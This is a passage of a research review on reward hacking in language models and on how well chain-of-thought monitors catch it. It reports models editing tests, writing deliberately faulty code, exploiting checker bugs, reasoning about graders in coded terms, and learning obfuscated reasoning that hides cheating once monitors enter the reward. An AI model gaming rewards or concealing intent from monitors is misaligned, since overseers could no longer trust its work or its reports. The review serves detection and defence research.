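| Nemotron | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The average score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, so an exploit can stay out of the reasoning even without a direct conflict between the prompt and the reward. The score rose only for gpt-oss-120b, which listed more topics than the other models. Longer reasoning did not explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly more and was still much harder to monitor.

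### Training a model to state its reward

The models tended to discuss what was in the prompt, whatever the reward was. Yan and Hewitt used this tendency in a remedy called reward description training, which puts a guess about the reward into the prompt. It does not require knowing what the exploit is or what the true reward should have been.

1. During an ordinary training run, the developer saves the model's answers to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps, together with their rewards.
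2. Afterwards, another language model looks at the five prompts whose rewards varied most. It compares the answers that scored well with those that scored badly and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. The developer adds each guess to the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. Training starts again from the untrained model. For each prompt, half of the sampled answers come from a version that includes the description and half from a version without it. The update treats them all as responses to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to state the reward even when nobody has described it.

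Using the description for only half of the samples is important because when every sample had it, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, even for low-scoring answers, so mentioning it gave no advantage in training. When only half have it, the samples that mention the reward tend to score higher than those that do not.

The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%. After this training, one coding model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" in its reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt gave such reasoning to the untrained coding models, the exploit rate was 28 percentage points higher than with the ordinary reasoning, so the statements had some influence on the answer.

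The gain in g-mean² was smaller because false alarms also increased. The size of the gain depends on what the monitor has to predict. The usual score measures how well it predicts whether a particular answer is an exploit. Yan and Hewitt also calculated a reward-intent score, which measures how well the monitor predicts whether the model was trained on the misspecified reward. The table shows both scores, averaged over the three models.

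| Task | Exploit score, before | Exploit score, after | Reward-intent score, before | Reward-intent score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

After the remedy, coding has the lowest exploit score and the highest reward-intent score. This is because a model that tries to write a faulty program sometimes makes it so faulty that it fails all ten tests. The model then earns no reward, so Yan and Hewitt do not label the answer an exploit. If the monitor flags the run because the model wrote in its reasoning that it would produce a faulty program, the flag counts as a false alarm in the exploit score but as correct in the reward-intent score.

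Other false alarms involved the control models, especially on the judging task. There, the true reward was inferred to favor an exact tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged reasoning that followed this description. Yan and Hewitt count these flags as errors, but the monitor may have detected a flaw in the supposedly correct reward. The prompt asked for a fair judgment, yet a model that always declares a tie earns the full true reward without comparing the answers.

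The descriptions can also be wrong. For two of the coding controls, the guess was that the reward favoured code resembling a standard or reference solution, but it only counted passed tests. A model trained on such a guess could describe a reward that doesn't exist. The remedy also changed what one model learned. On the length task, the share of gpt-oss-120b's answers that exceeded the limit fell from 100% to 45%, and its exploit score fell from 0.23 to 0.17.

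### Leaked answers and faulty checkers

Wang and colleagues used smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics and coding tasks.

| | Leaked answer | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | The checker also accepts any negative number |
| Coding | The prompt contains a correct solution and tells the model not to use it | The checker also accepts any program containing the word "else" |

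Wang and colleagues trained some copies of each model with a loophole until these earned more reward than copies trained without one. To identify answers that relied on a leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with leaks solved 75% of the mathematics problems when the leaked answer was correct, 20% when there was no leaked answer and 1% when it was wrong. The copy trained without leaks solved about 27% in all three cases. To identify answers that exploited a flawed reward, they ran the answers through the original checker.

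The monitors were larger Qwen models, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for coding. They judged whether each response solved the problem or exploited a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues compared these monitors with their own method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). TRACE measures how early in its reasoning a model can give an answer that earns the reward, regardless of the reasoning's content. A model that copies a leaked answer can give it from the start, whereas one that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning first.

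One of their examples asks how many irregular triangles can be made by joining three corners of a cube. The answer is 24, and the problem is also numbered 24. In its reasoning, the model defines an irregular triangle and correctly counts 56 triangles in all. It then makes a mistake, gets 16 − 36 = −20, and writes that this is clearly incorrect. After a "re-evaluation", it concludes that the answer is 24. A reader could easily think the model had corrected its own mistake.

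TRACE tests this as follows:

1. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and so on.
2. At each cut, it ends the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics problems it samples five answers.
3. It records the share of those answers that earn the reward.
4. It plots this share against the percentage of reasoning used and takes the area under the curve as the score.

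In the cube example, the model answers 24 when cut off after 10% of its reasoning, before it has counted anything. It gives the same answer when cut off just after calculating −20. If all five samples were 24 at every cut, the score would be about 1. Suppose an honest model earned no reward at the first six of ten cuts, then got one, two, four and five of its five answers right at the last four. Its score would be about (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1) / 10, or 0.24.

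TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average before training. This assumes that the original model wasn't already using the loophole. It also assumes that the task needs reasoning, since a model that can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question will score high without any leak.

Wang and colleagues report their results as F1 scores:

| Task and model | Leak, monitor | Leak, TRACE | Flawed reward, monitor | Flawed reward, TRACE |
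|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The two scores are missing because the model stopped writing reasoning once it learned to exploit the checker, so neither method had any reasoning to analyze. This resembles the collapsed reasoning in Yan and Hewitt's coding runs, although here the exploit no longer needed a sensible program.

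In mathematics, the monitor usually did worse on the flawed reward than on the leak. The Qwen models had learned to reason normally and add a minus sign at the end, so their reasoning was almost the same as an honest model's. In one run, the model calculated 115,200 and then answered −115,200. In coding, the monitor did worse on the leak. Programs that exploited the flawed reward were stuffed with unnecessary "else" branches and often made no sense, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge made the monitor's job easier. A solution copied from the leak looked like good code, and the model's reasoning before it was a plausible account of how to write it, even though the prompt included an instruction to admit to any cheating.

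The kind of loophole therefore predicted little about how visible the exploit was. Bugs in mathematics and coding checkers both allow verifier exploits, but the same model could exploit the mathematics bug with a single character and the coding bug only by writing strange code. TRACE did almost equally well on both loopholes in mathematics, averaging 0.92 for leaks and 0.91 for the flawed reward. Both kinds of exploit left similar evidence in the model's behaviour, but the text did not reflect that evidence equally well, so the monitor's scores varied.

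The monitor also did worse as the Qwen models grew. On leaks, its F1 score fell from 0.66 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.52 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and on the flawed reward it fell from 0.53 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better-written reasoning. Larger monitors helped. All the models in this experiment are very small by current standards, so the trend matters more than the exact scores.

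### How to read the F1 scores

F1 depends on the share of responses that are exploits, which can differ between loopholes. Wang and colleagues kept only responses that earned the reward, taking the exploits from models trained with loopholes and the honest answers from models trained without them. Judging by the success rates above, about 73% of the responses were exploits for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on leaked mathematics answers. A monitor that flagged every response would then have an F1 of about 0.84, higher than the actual monitor's 0.66. TRACE's 0.93 is 0.27 above the actual monitor but only about 0.09 above flagging everything.

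Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with a different monitor in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of two small Qwen models. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X, a leaked answer with no explanation, and a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics or any solution containing a "2" in coding. The models were not trained on the professor's hint, but the other two shortcuts were present during training.

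| Task and model | Professor's hint | Leaked answer | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Coding, Qwen3 4B | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

In mathematics, the monitor's F1 was almost the same for all three shortcuts. In coding, it was highest for the professor's hint, and again higher for the faulty checker than for the leaked solution. Deferring to a professor is the closest of the three to sycophancy, so in coding the verifier exploits were harder to catch. However, the proportion of exploits may again have differed between the shortcuts, and a quoted professor is an unusually conspicuous hint.

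Zhang and colleagues also ran TRACE, which scored 0.84 to 0.91 on the leaks and faulty checkers in mathematics, supporting the original finding. Their own method, ConfLens, uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers to measure how soon it commits to one. It was about as accurate as TRACE in mathematics and ran roughly ten times as fast. It also needs no verifier, whereas TRACE needs one to score each early answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a third approach, which summarises how training on the reasoning would change the model's weights. On mathematics, coding and logic tasks, it detected exploits over 25% better, in relative terms, than baselines that included TRACE and a monitor.

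All three methods need access to the model, and in some cases to its internal probabilities or gradients, so an outside customer who sees only text could not use them. A developer could use them to find exploits that the reasoning conceals, at least on problems with a definite answer. TRACE would be harder to apply to flattery, because an assistant can often decide to agree with a user without much reasoning, and an honest assistant can do the same when the user is right.

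### How closely these rewards resemble real ones

Nearly all the exploits in these experiments are verifier exploits, including some that look like reward model exploits. Yan and Hewitt calculated the reward for long answers by counting words and the reward for biased verdicts by subtraction. Wang and colleagues call their second kind of loophole "reward model", but it is a bug in a program that checks answers. No model in either study learned from a trained reward model.

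A learned reward responds to many features at once. A real reward model might favour longer answers on some topics, penalise hedging and reward correctness. Training against it could make answers slightly longer and more confident. The word-count reward depended only on length, and the models exceeded the limit every time. If monitors mostly missed an exploit that obvious, they may do even worse on ordinary padding. But a model that has to balance several qualities may plan its answer in more detail and mention more of those qualities in its reasoning.

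The judging task also differs from sycophancy, because the model being trained was itself the judge and its biased verdicts did not flatter anyone. The result is still relevant to sycophancy, since it shows that a model can learn a preference from its reward without mentioning it in its reasoning. But a model may be more likely to discuss a user's opinion, which is part of the conversation, than the name on a label.

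The coding reward also differs from typical faulty tests. An ordinary incomplete test suite gives full reward to correct programs and to some faulty ones. Here a correct program earned nothing, so the model had to learn to write programs that were wrong by the right amount. It also had no test file to read or edit. The low scores are therefore consistent with the 95% recall on test tampering at OpenAI, where the monitor could see both the reasoning and the actions, but they show that this high recall does not extend to every exploit of a coding reward.

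The benchmark in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) does include tampering. It uses transcripts from public datasets, and the same monitors classify each one as an exploit or clean. The table gives their accuracy on three categories. "Style" covers padding and other surface features that raise a score. "Gaming a check" mostly means passing an automatic test without a genuine solution, for example by hardcoding the expected output.

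| Monitor | Tampering with the reward code | Style | Gaming a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 66.2% | 85.6% |

Four of the five monitors were best at recognising tampering, which fits the idea that an edited grader is easy to see. But they were better at recognising style exploits than gaming a check, so their performance differed more between the two kinds of verifier exploit (tampering and gaming a check) than between tampering and style. The fifth monitor, GPT-5 Nano, had the opposite pattern because it raised many false alarms.

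These figures are much higher than those from the training experiments, and they probably overstate how visible stylistic exploits are. In one example from Quan and colleagues, the task is to write a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how often it uses positive words, and the exploit is to fill it with superlatives. The exploit is obvious to anyone who knows the scoring rule, but such a rule would not appear in a user's request to a chat assistant or in the assistant's training prompts. The categories also come from different datasets, so the clean examples may have been easier to recognise in some categories than in others. Sycophancy appears only in multiple-choice questions, which Quan and colleagues left out of this comparison.

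No published study appears to have trained models against both a real preference model and a real verifier and used the same monitor for both. Beigi and colleagues used a reward model even for their coding exploits. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) trained models on simulated human preferences and studied whether the resulting reasoning could mislead monitors. In one setting, the preference model gave high scores to harmful answers, and a model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank gave instructions after four rounds of training. That study does not seem to have included matching models trained against a verifier.

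Labelling exploits would be the hardest part of the missing experiment. Researchers could identify tampering with the verifier by restoring the original tests. To identify exploits of the preference model, they would need independent people to judge whether a higher-scoring answer was really better, and a control model trained on those judgments.

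## Why does some exploitation appear in the reasoning and some not?

In OpenAI's training runs, monitors caught nearly all the test tampering they were scored on, while Yan and Hewitt's monitor did no better on coding exploits than on overlong answers. Whether an exploit shows up in the reasoning must therefore depend on more than the source of the reward. It may depend on how much planning the exploit takes, whether the model ever decides to commit it, whether the model regards it as cheating, and whether the same text misleads both the reward model and the monitor. Several of these explanations could apply to one run.

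### Exploits that take planning

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task has more dependent steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When an exploit is elaborate enough to require this, a monitor can read the plan. Simple exploits, such as agreeing with a user or adding a paragraph, probably don't require written steps, so the reasoning may omit the exploit or justify an answer the model had already chosen.

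In the Flaky-tools tasks in OpenAI's suite, a model can cheat just by claiming to have done the work. Monitors missed some of these lies, which fits this explanation. Guan and colleagues suggested that such a lie needs no reasoning, but they did not measure this.

Duzan and Stickland tested the role of planning directly. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which airline to book, and added a passing remark that counted against the model's usual choice, such as that one airline's parent company had broken the law on wages. In another version, they split this fact into links scattered through the prompt: the airline operates under licence from a second company, which contracts its ground handling to a third, which was fined for withholding overtime pay. They confirmed that the models could connect the airline to the fine only if allowed to reason.

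The monitor was told which remark to look for. When a model changed its choice, the monitor detected the remark's influence 12% of the time if the remark was plain and 51% if it was a chain. For Claude Opus 4.5, detection rose from 6% to 76%. This is good evidence that an influence becomes more visible when the model has to reason about it, though the monitor still missed about half the chain cases.

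As models improve, they may be able to plan moderately complicated exploits without writing the plan down. A chain of six links was enough to force most of the models to reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed 15.

Models also write down influences that they can act on without planning. When Duzan and Stickland asked for code and let the model choose the software library, a remark about a colleague's preference or an ethical concern often changed the choice. The monitor detected the remark's influence in 93% of cases, perhaps because models are used to explaining their technical choices. But detection fell to 57% when the system prompt told the models to treat anything unrelated to engineering as background noise.

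An exploit can also require no reasoning even when the task does. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that reasons at length, realises it can't solve a problem honestly, and then hard-codes the expected outputs, which takes no further planning. Its reasoning could contain pages of honest work and nothing about the exploit. Bürger and colleagues expect a monitor to succeed when the exploit itself takes many consecutive reasoning steps, but they did not test such cases.

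One experiment tested whether an influence can stay hidden in reasoning that the model needs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. The analysis covered cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without reasoning. Removing one fact at a time and sampling many answers showed that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never gave either fact a role in the diagnosis.

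Most of the influence of these facts must have worked through the reasoning without appearing in it. To check whether the model had instead applied them after finishing its reasoning, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, inserted the fact at the point where the model settled on an answer, and made it answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. A user's opinion could bias a long analysis in the same way, although the facts in this experiment were legitimate evidence, so using them was not an exploit.

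### Decisions and gradual drift

An agent overwrites a test file at an identifiable moment, but a sycophantic reply may have no such moment if training has made agreeable wording slightly more likely throughout.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal result is the exponential formula that Shapira and colleagues use. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it with β as the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β now means stronger training. Suppose every answer either agrees with the user or corrects the user, and the reward model scores agreement higher by Δ. Then:

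new odds of agreeing = original odds × exp(Δ / β)

If Δ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the odds increase by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time, without any reasoning about reward. Spread evenly over a 200-token reply, the change would be about 1% per token, since 1.01^200 is about 7.3.

This is a toy model. Real answers don't fall into two groups with a constant gap in reward, and real training only approximates the ideal result. But the formula also implies that training doesn't change the relative odds of two answers with the same reward, which may matter for monitoring. Suppose the original model admitted in its reasoning that it wanted to please the user in one of every 20 agreeing answers. If the admission doesn't affect the reward, the trained model will agree much more often but still admit this in one of every 20 agreeing answers,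 so its sycophancy will be no easier to see.

Verifiers can cause the same drift. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training against human preferences and training against a verifier can share this objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. Suppose an agent can't solve a problem honestly, and editing the test earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. With β still at 0.05, the odds of editing it are multiplied by exp(20), or about 485 million. At the objective's optimum, an agent that originally made the edit once in a million attempts would make it 99.8% of the time. In practice, training might never find such a rare edit, because it can reinforce only what the model tries.

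Tampering can therefore become a habit too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about how it earns reward.

Whether exploitation appears in the reasoning may depend on what the model did before training. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimising against a reward model amplifies existing biases but doesn't create them. Before this training, models already agree with users fairly often and give ordinary reasons for it, so training reinforces those reasons along with the agreement. But the first time a model tampers with a test, it has probably had to work out how, so training reinforces reasoning that contains a plan.

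Yan and Hewitt's results fit the idea of drift, because the reasoning kept following the prompt while the answers followed the reward. Duszenko's experiments fit it less well, because the change was not spread evenly. In some conversations, a single sentence turned the model towards the user's answer. But that sentence was more often a plausible false argument than a decision to please the user.

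Training on a reward model can also favour one distinctive trick. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 0.3. Corrections score higher on average, but if the original model agreed half the time and β is 0.05, the trained model will agree 74% of the time. Almost all of that agreement comes from the rare high-scoring answers, which rise from 2.5% of all answers to 71%. If those answers share a recognisable trick, such as opening with lavish praise, the exploit could be easier to spot than a gradual change in tone.

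### Whether the model regards the exploit as cheating

A model may describe tampering as cheating because it recognises it as such, but not describe flattery that way because it regards flattery as good service. On one of OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, a model considered replacing the clock functions to pass a speed test and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether models regard flattery as helpful.

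Flaky-tools is a problem for this explanation because claiming to have finished work that was never done is plainly dishonest. If recognising dishonesty were enough to make a model write about it, these lies should have been among the easiest to catch.

Whether a model recognizes an exploit seems to affect how it describes it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let the model pass every comparison with the expected answer by returning a special object that Python treats as equal to anything.

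The researchers then showed a fixed set of exploits to versions of the model saved during training, and classified how each version reasoned about them. At step 40, the model treated 82% of the exploits as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged that 11% were incorrect. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were incorrect. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

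The exploits were the same throughout training and took no more planning at the end, so this result supports recognition as the explanation better than it supports the need for reasoning. A monitor looking for admissions would have found few early in training, but one that understood the code might not have needed them, because even the early reasoning described an object designed to compare as equal to anything.

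Researchers could similarly ask a model whether its own flattering replies are accurate, whether a rater would like them, and why. If the model readily identified the flattery when asked but never mentioned it in its reasoning, failure to recognise flattery could not explain the omission.

### Text that persuades both the reward model and the monitor

A test suite runs the code, so a persuasive code comment cannot make a failing program pass. A reward model reads the answer, as many monitors do, and reward models and monitors are usually language models trained on similar text. Training against a reward model favours the answers it overrates, and the monitor may overrate the same ones.

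How many reward model exploits a monitor catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates 5% of bad answers and the monitor misses 20% of all bad answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the monitor will catch 80% of the answers that the reward model overrates, but if the monitor's misses include all of those answers, it will catch none of them. The monitor catches 80% of all bad answers in both cases, so testing it on a random sample of bad answers would not reveal this overlap.

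The few final responses that fooled monitors in OpenAI's large training runs support the idea that monitors and reward models share a weakness, because the text seemed designed to fool a reward model. But Guan and colleagues describe these cases as anecdotal and give no rate. The cases also show how a monitor can misjudge an answer it has read, but don't explain why an exploit would be missing from the reasoning.

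*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides indirect support by comparing real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. In training, the simulated monitors suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for a model to learn. Real monitors therefore seem to have consistent weaknesses, though the experiment did not test whether reward models share them.

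A monitor built on a different model from the reward model may avoid many of the reward model's mistakes. In the earlier experiment with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model scored the two groups almost equally, but GPT-4 rated the exploits far lower.

### Models that reason openly about graders

Some models discuss the judge at length in their reasoning, which is unexpected if pleasing a judge takes little planning. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* examines versions of o3 from before its safety training. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given.

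In one scenario, the model was under pressure to falsify a log of measurements. It speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge how believable its response was, or might search for certain keywords. In another, it considered which answers would "maximize final reward", which a monitor could easily recognize as an attempt to please a grader.

Such reasoning became more common as training went on. It increased even in the log scenario, where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain that increase. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

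The post supports the explanation that exploitation appears in the reasoning when the model needs to reason to do it. The model did not know how these scenarios would be graded, so it had to work this out from clues. A model that has learned from many thousands of ratings that people like agreement does not need to work out what will be rewarded. The increase also fits the toy model of drift only if reasoning about graders helps to earn reward, and OpenAI thinks such reasoning is broadly useful for this.

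Open reasoning can still be hard to monitor. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

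Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, whether or not it mentions the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The score is a simple difference:

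grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The two copies differ only in their beliefs about who prefers which style, so a positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The gap tended to grow between the early and late versions of o3. It was also larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On one coding style, that version's gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original. These results favour choice over drift, because a fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on such beliefs without stating them, so even a deliberate exploit may not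 appear in the reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether their coding model recognized flaws that it didn't mention in its reasoning. They showed it solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw it exploited. The model began to identify exploitable flaws at around step 103, about 60 steps before it was exploiting them regularly. About a third (32.7%) of the recognition these questions revealed was missing from the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems.

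This result counts against drift as a full explanation, since the model could explain the exploits before it used them often. It also counts against the idea that models leave out an exploit only because they don't recognise it. It better fits the explanation that models mention an exploit when they need to reason about it, because a model that has learned a simple trick doesn't have to explain it again each time. However, a direct question may make a model notice a flaw it wasn't thinking about when it wrote the solution, so models may have understood a smaller share of their unmentioned exploits than their answers suggest.

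## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward?

A developer whose monitor catches most cheating may want to use it in training too, withholding reward from every flagged run to try to stop the model from cheating. But the reward then depends on the monitor's verdict, so the model can also earn reward by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

### OpenAI's penalty experiment

Baker and colleagues made a monitor's verdict part of the reward for the coding agent that could edit its own tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, and it saw only the agent's reasoning. They rewarded one copy of the agent for passing all the tests and another for passing them without triggering the monitor. They still identified cheating by restoring the original tests, so the count of cheating did not depend on the monitor.

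Throughout training, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the baseline agent. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall on that cheating fell to near zero, although the same monitor had caught nearly all of the baseline agent's cheating. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, in which the model keeps exploiting the reward but its reasoning no longer shows the intent.

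The cheating could still be detected, since the edited tests were in the transcript. Baker and colleagues say exploits this simple could get through only because the monitor did not see the agent's actions.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They trained it on hard mathematics problems with a checker that also accepted any negative number, and based part of the reward on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the checker.

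### Rejecting flagged answers

A developer could instead leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor afterwards, discarding each flagged answer and having the model try again. Baker and colleagues compared the two approaches by letting each agent attempt a problem up to 32 times and keeping the first attempt that the monitor did not flag.

Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent with rejection, without more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate of cheating among the penalised agent's accepted answers began to rise quickly, while the baseline agent's stayed low.

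Rejection had a different drawback. By the middle of training, the baseline agent often made 32 attempts without producing an answer that the monitor accepted. A monitor that flags each attempt with 98% probability would reject all 32 about 52% of the time. The developer then has no answer, but knows that something is wrong. The penalised agent could always produce an answer that the monitor accepted, so the developer would get no such warning.

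### How the evidence can disappear while the cheating continues

A penalty on flagged reasoning treats an honest solution and an unnoticed exploit in exactly the same way. Suppose that an agent's runs start out like this:

| Kind of run | Share of runs | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 38% | 1 | 0 |
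| Cheating that the monitor misses | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | 50% | 0 | 0 |

At first, 80% of the passing runs cheat and the monitor's recall is 95%. With the penalty, only honest passing runs and cheating runs that the monitor misses earn any reward. If training makes both more common and keeps their ratio at five to one, the share of passing runs that cheat will fall to about 17% and the monitor's recall will fall to zero. Roughly the same thing happened at OpenAI.

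The ratio won't necessarily stay at five to one. When the agent can't solve a problem honestly, only unnoticed cheating earns a reward, so training will reinforce it whenever it occurs. Rejecting flagged answers lets through the same 2% of runs, but it doesn't train the agent to produce more of them.

A developer who has only the monitor cannot tell these outcomes apart. The monitor raises 9 correct alarms if 10 runs in 1,000 cheat and it catches 90% of them, or if 300 cheat and it catches 3%. In both cases the alarms have become rare and the tests are passing.

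Baker and colleagues could tell the difference by restoring the original tests. If developers had a check like that for every task, they could stop training before obfuscation began and keep the early gains. No such check exists, so Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to leave the reasoning unpenalised and accept somewhat less capable or more expensive models. They call this tradeoff a monitorability tax.

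### Narrow and broad penalties

Some penalties on reasoning do less damage than this. Guan and colleagues added two kinds of penalty to an ordinary OpenAI training run, with a wide range of tasks and models about the size of o4-mini.

The broad version rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict, and monitorability across the evaluation suite dropped sharply. Much of the drop came from the reasoning getting shorter, but monitorability kept falling after the length levelled off.

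The narrow version penalised the model for mentioning any of three topics relevant to the evaluations, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks. The sycophancy tests showed no drop.

Narrow penalties may still be unsafe. Guan and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because the three topics rarely came up in training, so the model was seldom penalised. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the agent could cheat on every task. Guan and colleagues also ran few variations and make no strong claims. Still, the result suggests that a developer who accidentally penalises one topic may not lose visibility everywhere, and that a test suite without coding tasks would have missed the loss.

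### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

A developer can also drop flagged answers so that the model learns nothing from them. A benchmark from December 2025 compared this with penalizing them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in an environment where it could replace the function that ran the tests. It did so or tried to on 0.09% of problems before training, and cheated on about 79% after training with no intervention.

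With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

The researchers then flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalizing flagged answers still prevented more cheating than dropping them, but it also harmed the model's coding more, because good solutions were penalized when the monitor wrongly flagged them. Across all the monitors, models trained by dropping flagged answers scored about 2 points higher on coding than models trained with the penalty.

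A mostly accurate monitor can fail for a simple reason. In this environment, a model earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. A flagged exploit therefore earned 0.5 and a missed one 3.5. With a recall of 90%, the average was:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average on any problem the model couldn't solve. To remove this advantage, the penalty would have to be at least 3 divided by the recall, or 3.33 at 90% recall. One of the three runs with the 90% monitor and the penalty ended in heavy cheating, and the average cheating rate across the three was 15%.

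Two realistic monitors gave mixed results. A probe on the model's activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, but cheating ended at 0% in all three runs that used it for the penalty. Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the model's answers, was right only about half the time, mostly because of false alarms. It still caught roughly 85–95% of the exploits, and using it for a penalty kept cheating down but considerably reduced the model's coding ability. When the researchers dropped the answers it flagged instead of penalizing them, two of the three runs ended in cheating.

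In the runs that ended in cheating, monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, but there were too few of these runs to show that the models had adapted to the monitors. The experiment shows that a penalty can stop an exploit when the monitor is good enough and the penalty is large enough. It doesn't directly show what happens to reasoning when a monitor reads it, because the researchers had turned off the model's thinking mode.

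### Penalties based on internal states

If a penalty on the text teaches a model to change the text, a penalty based on the model's internal activations might be harder to satisfy without changing the behaviour. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. They trained a small classifier to recognise attempted shortcuts, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs, from the activations that the model produces while writing its code. The reward was:

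reward = R − λψ

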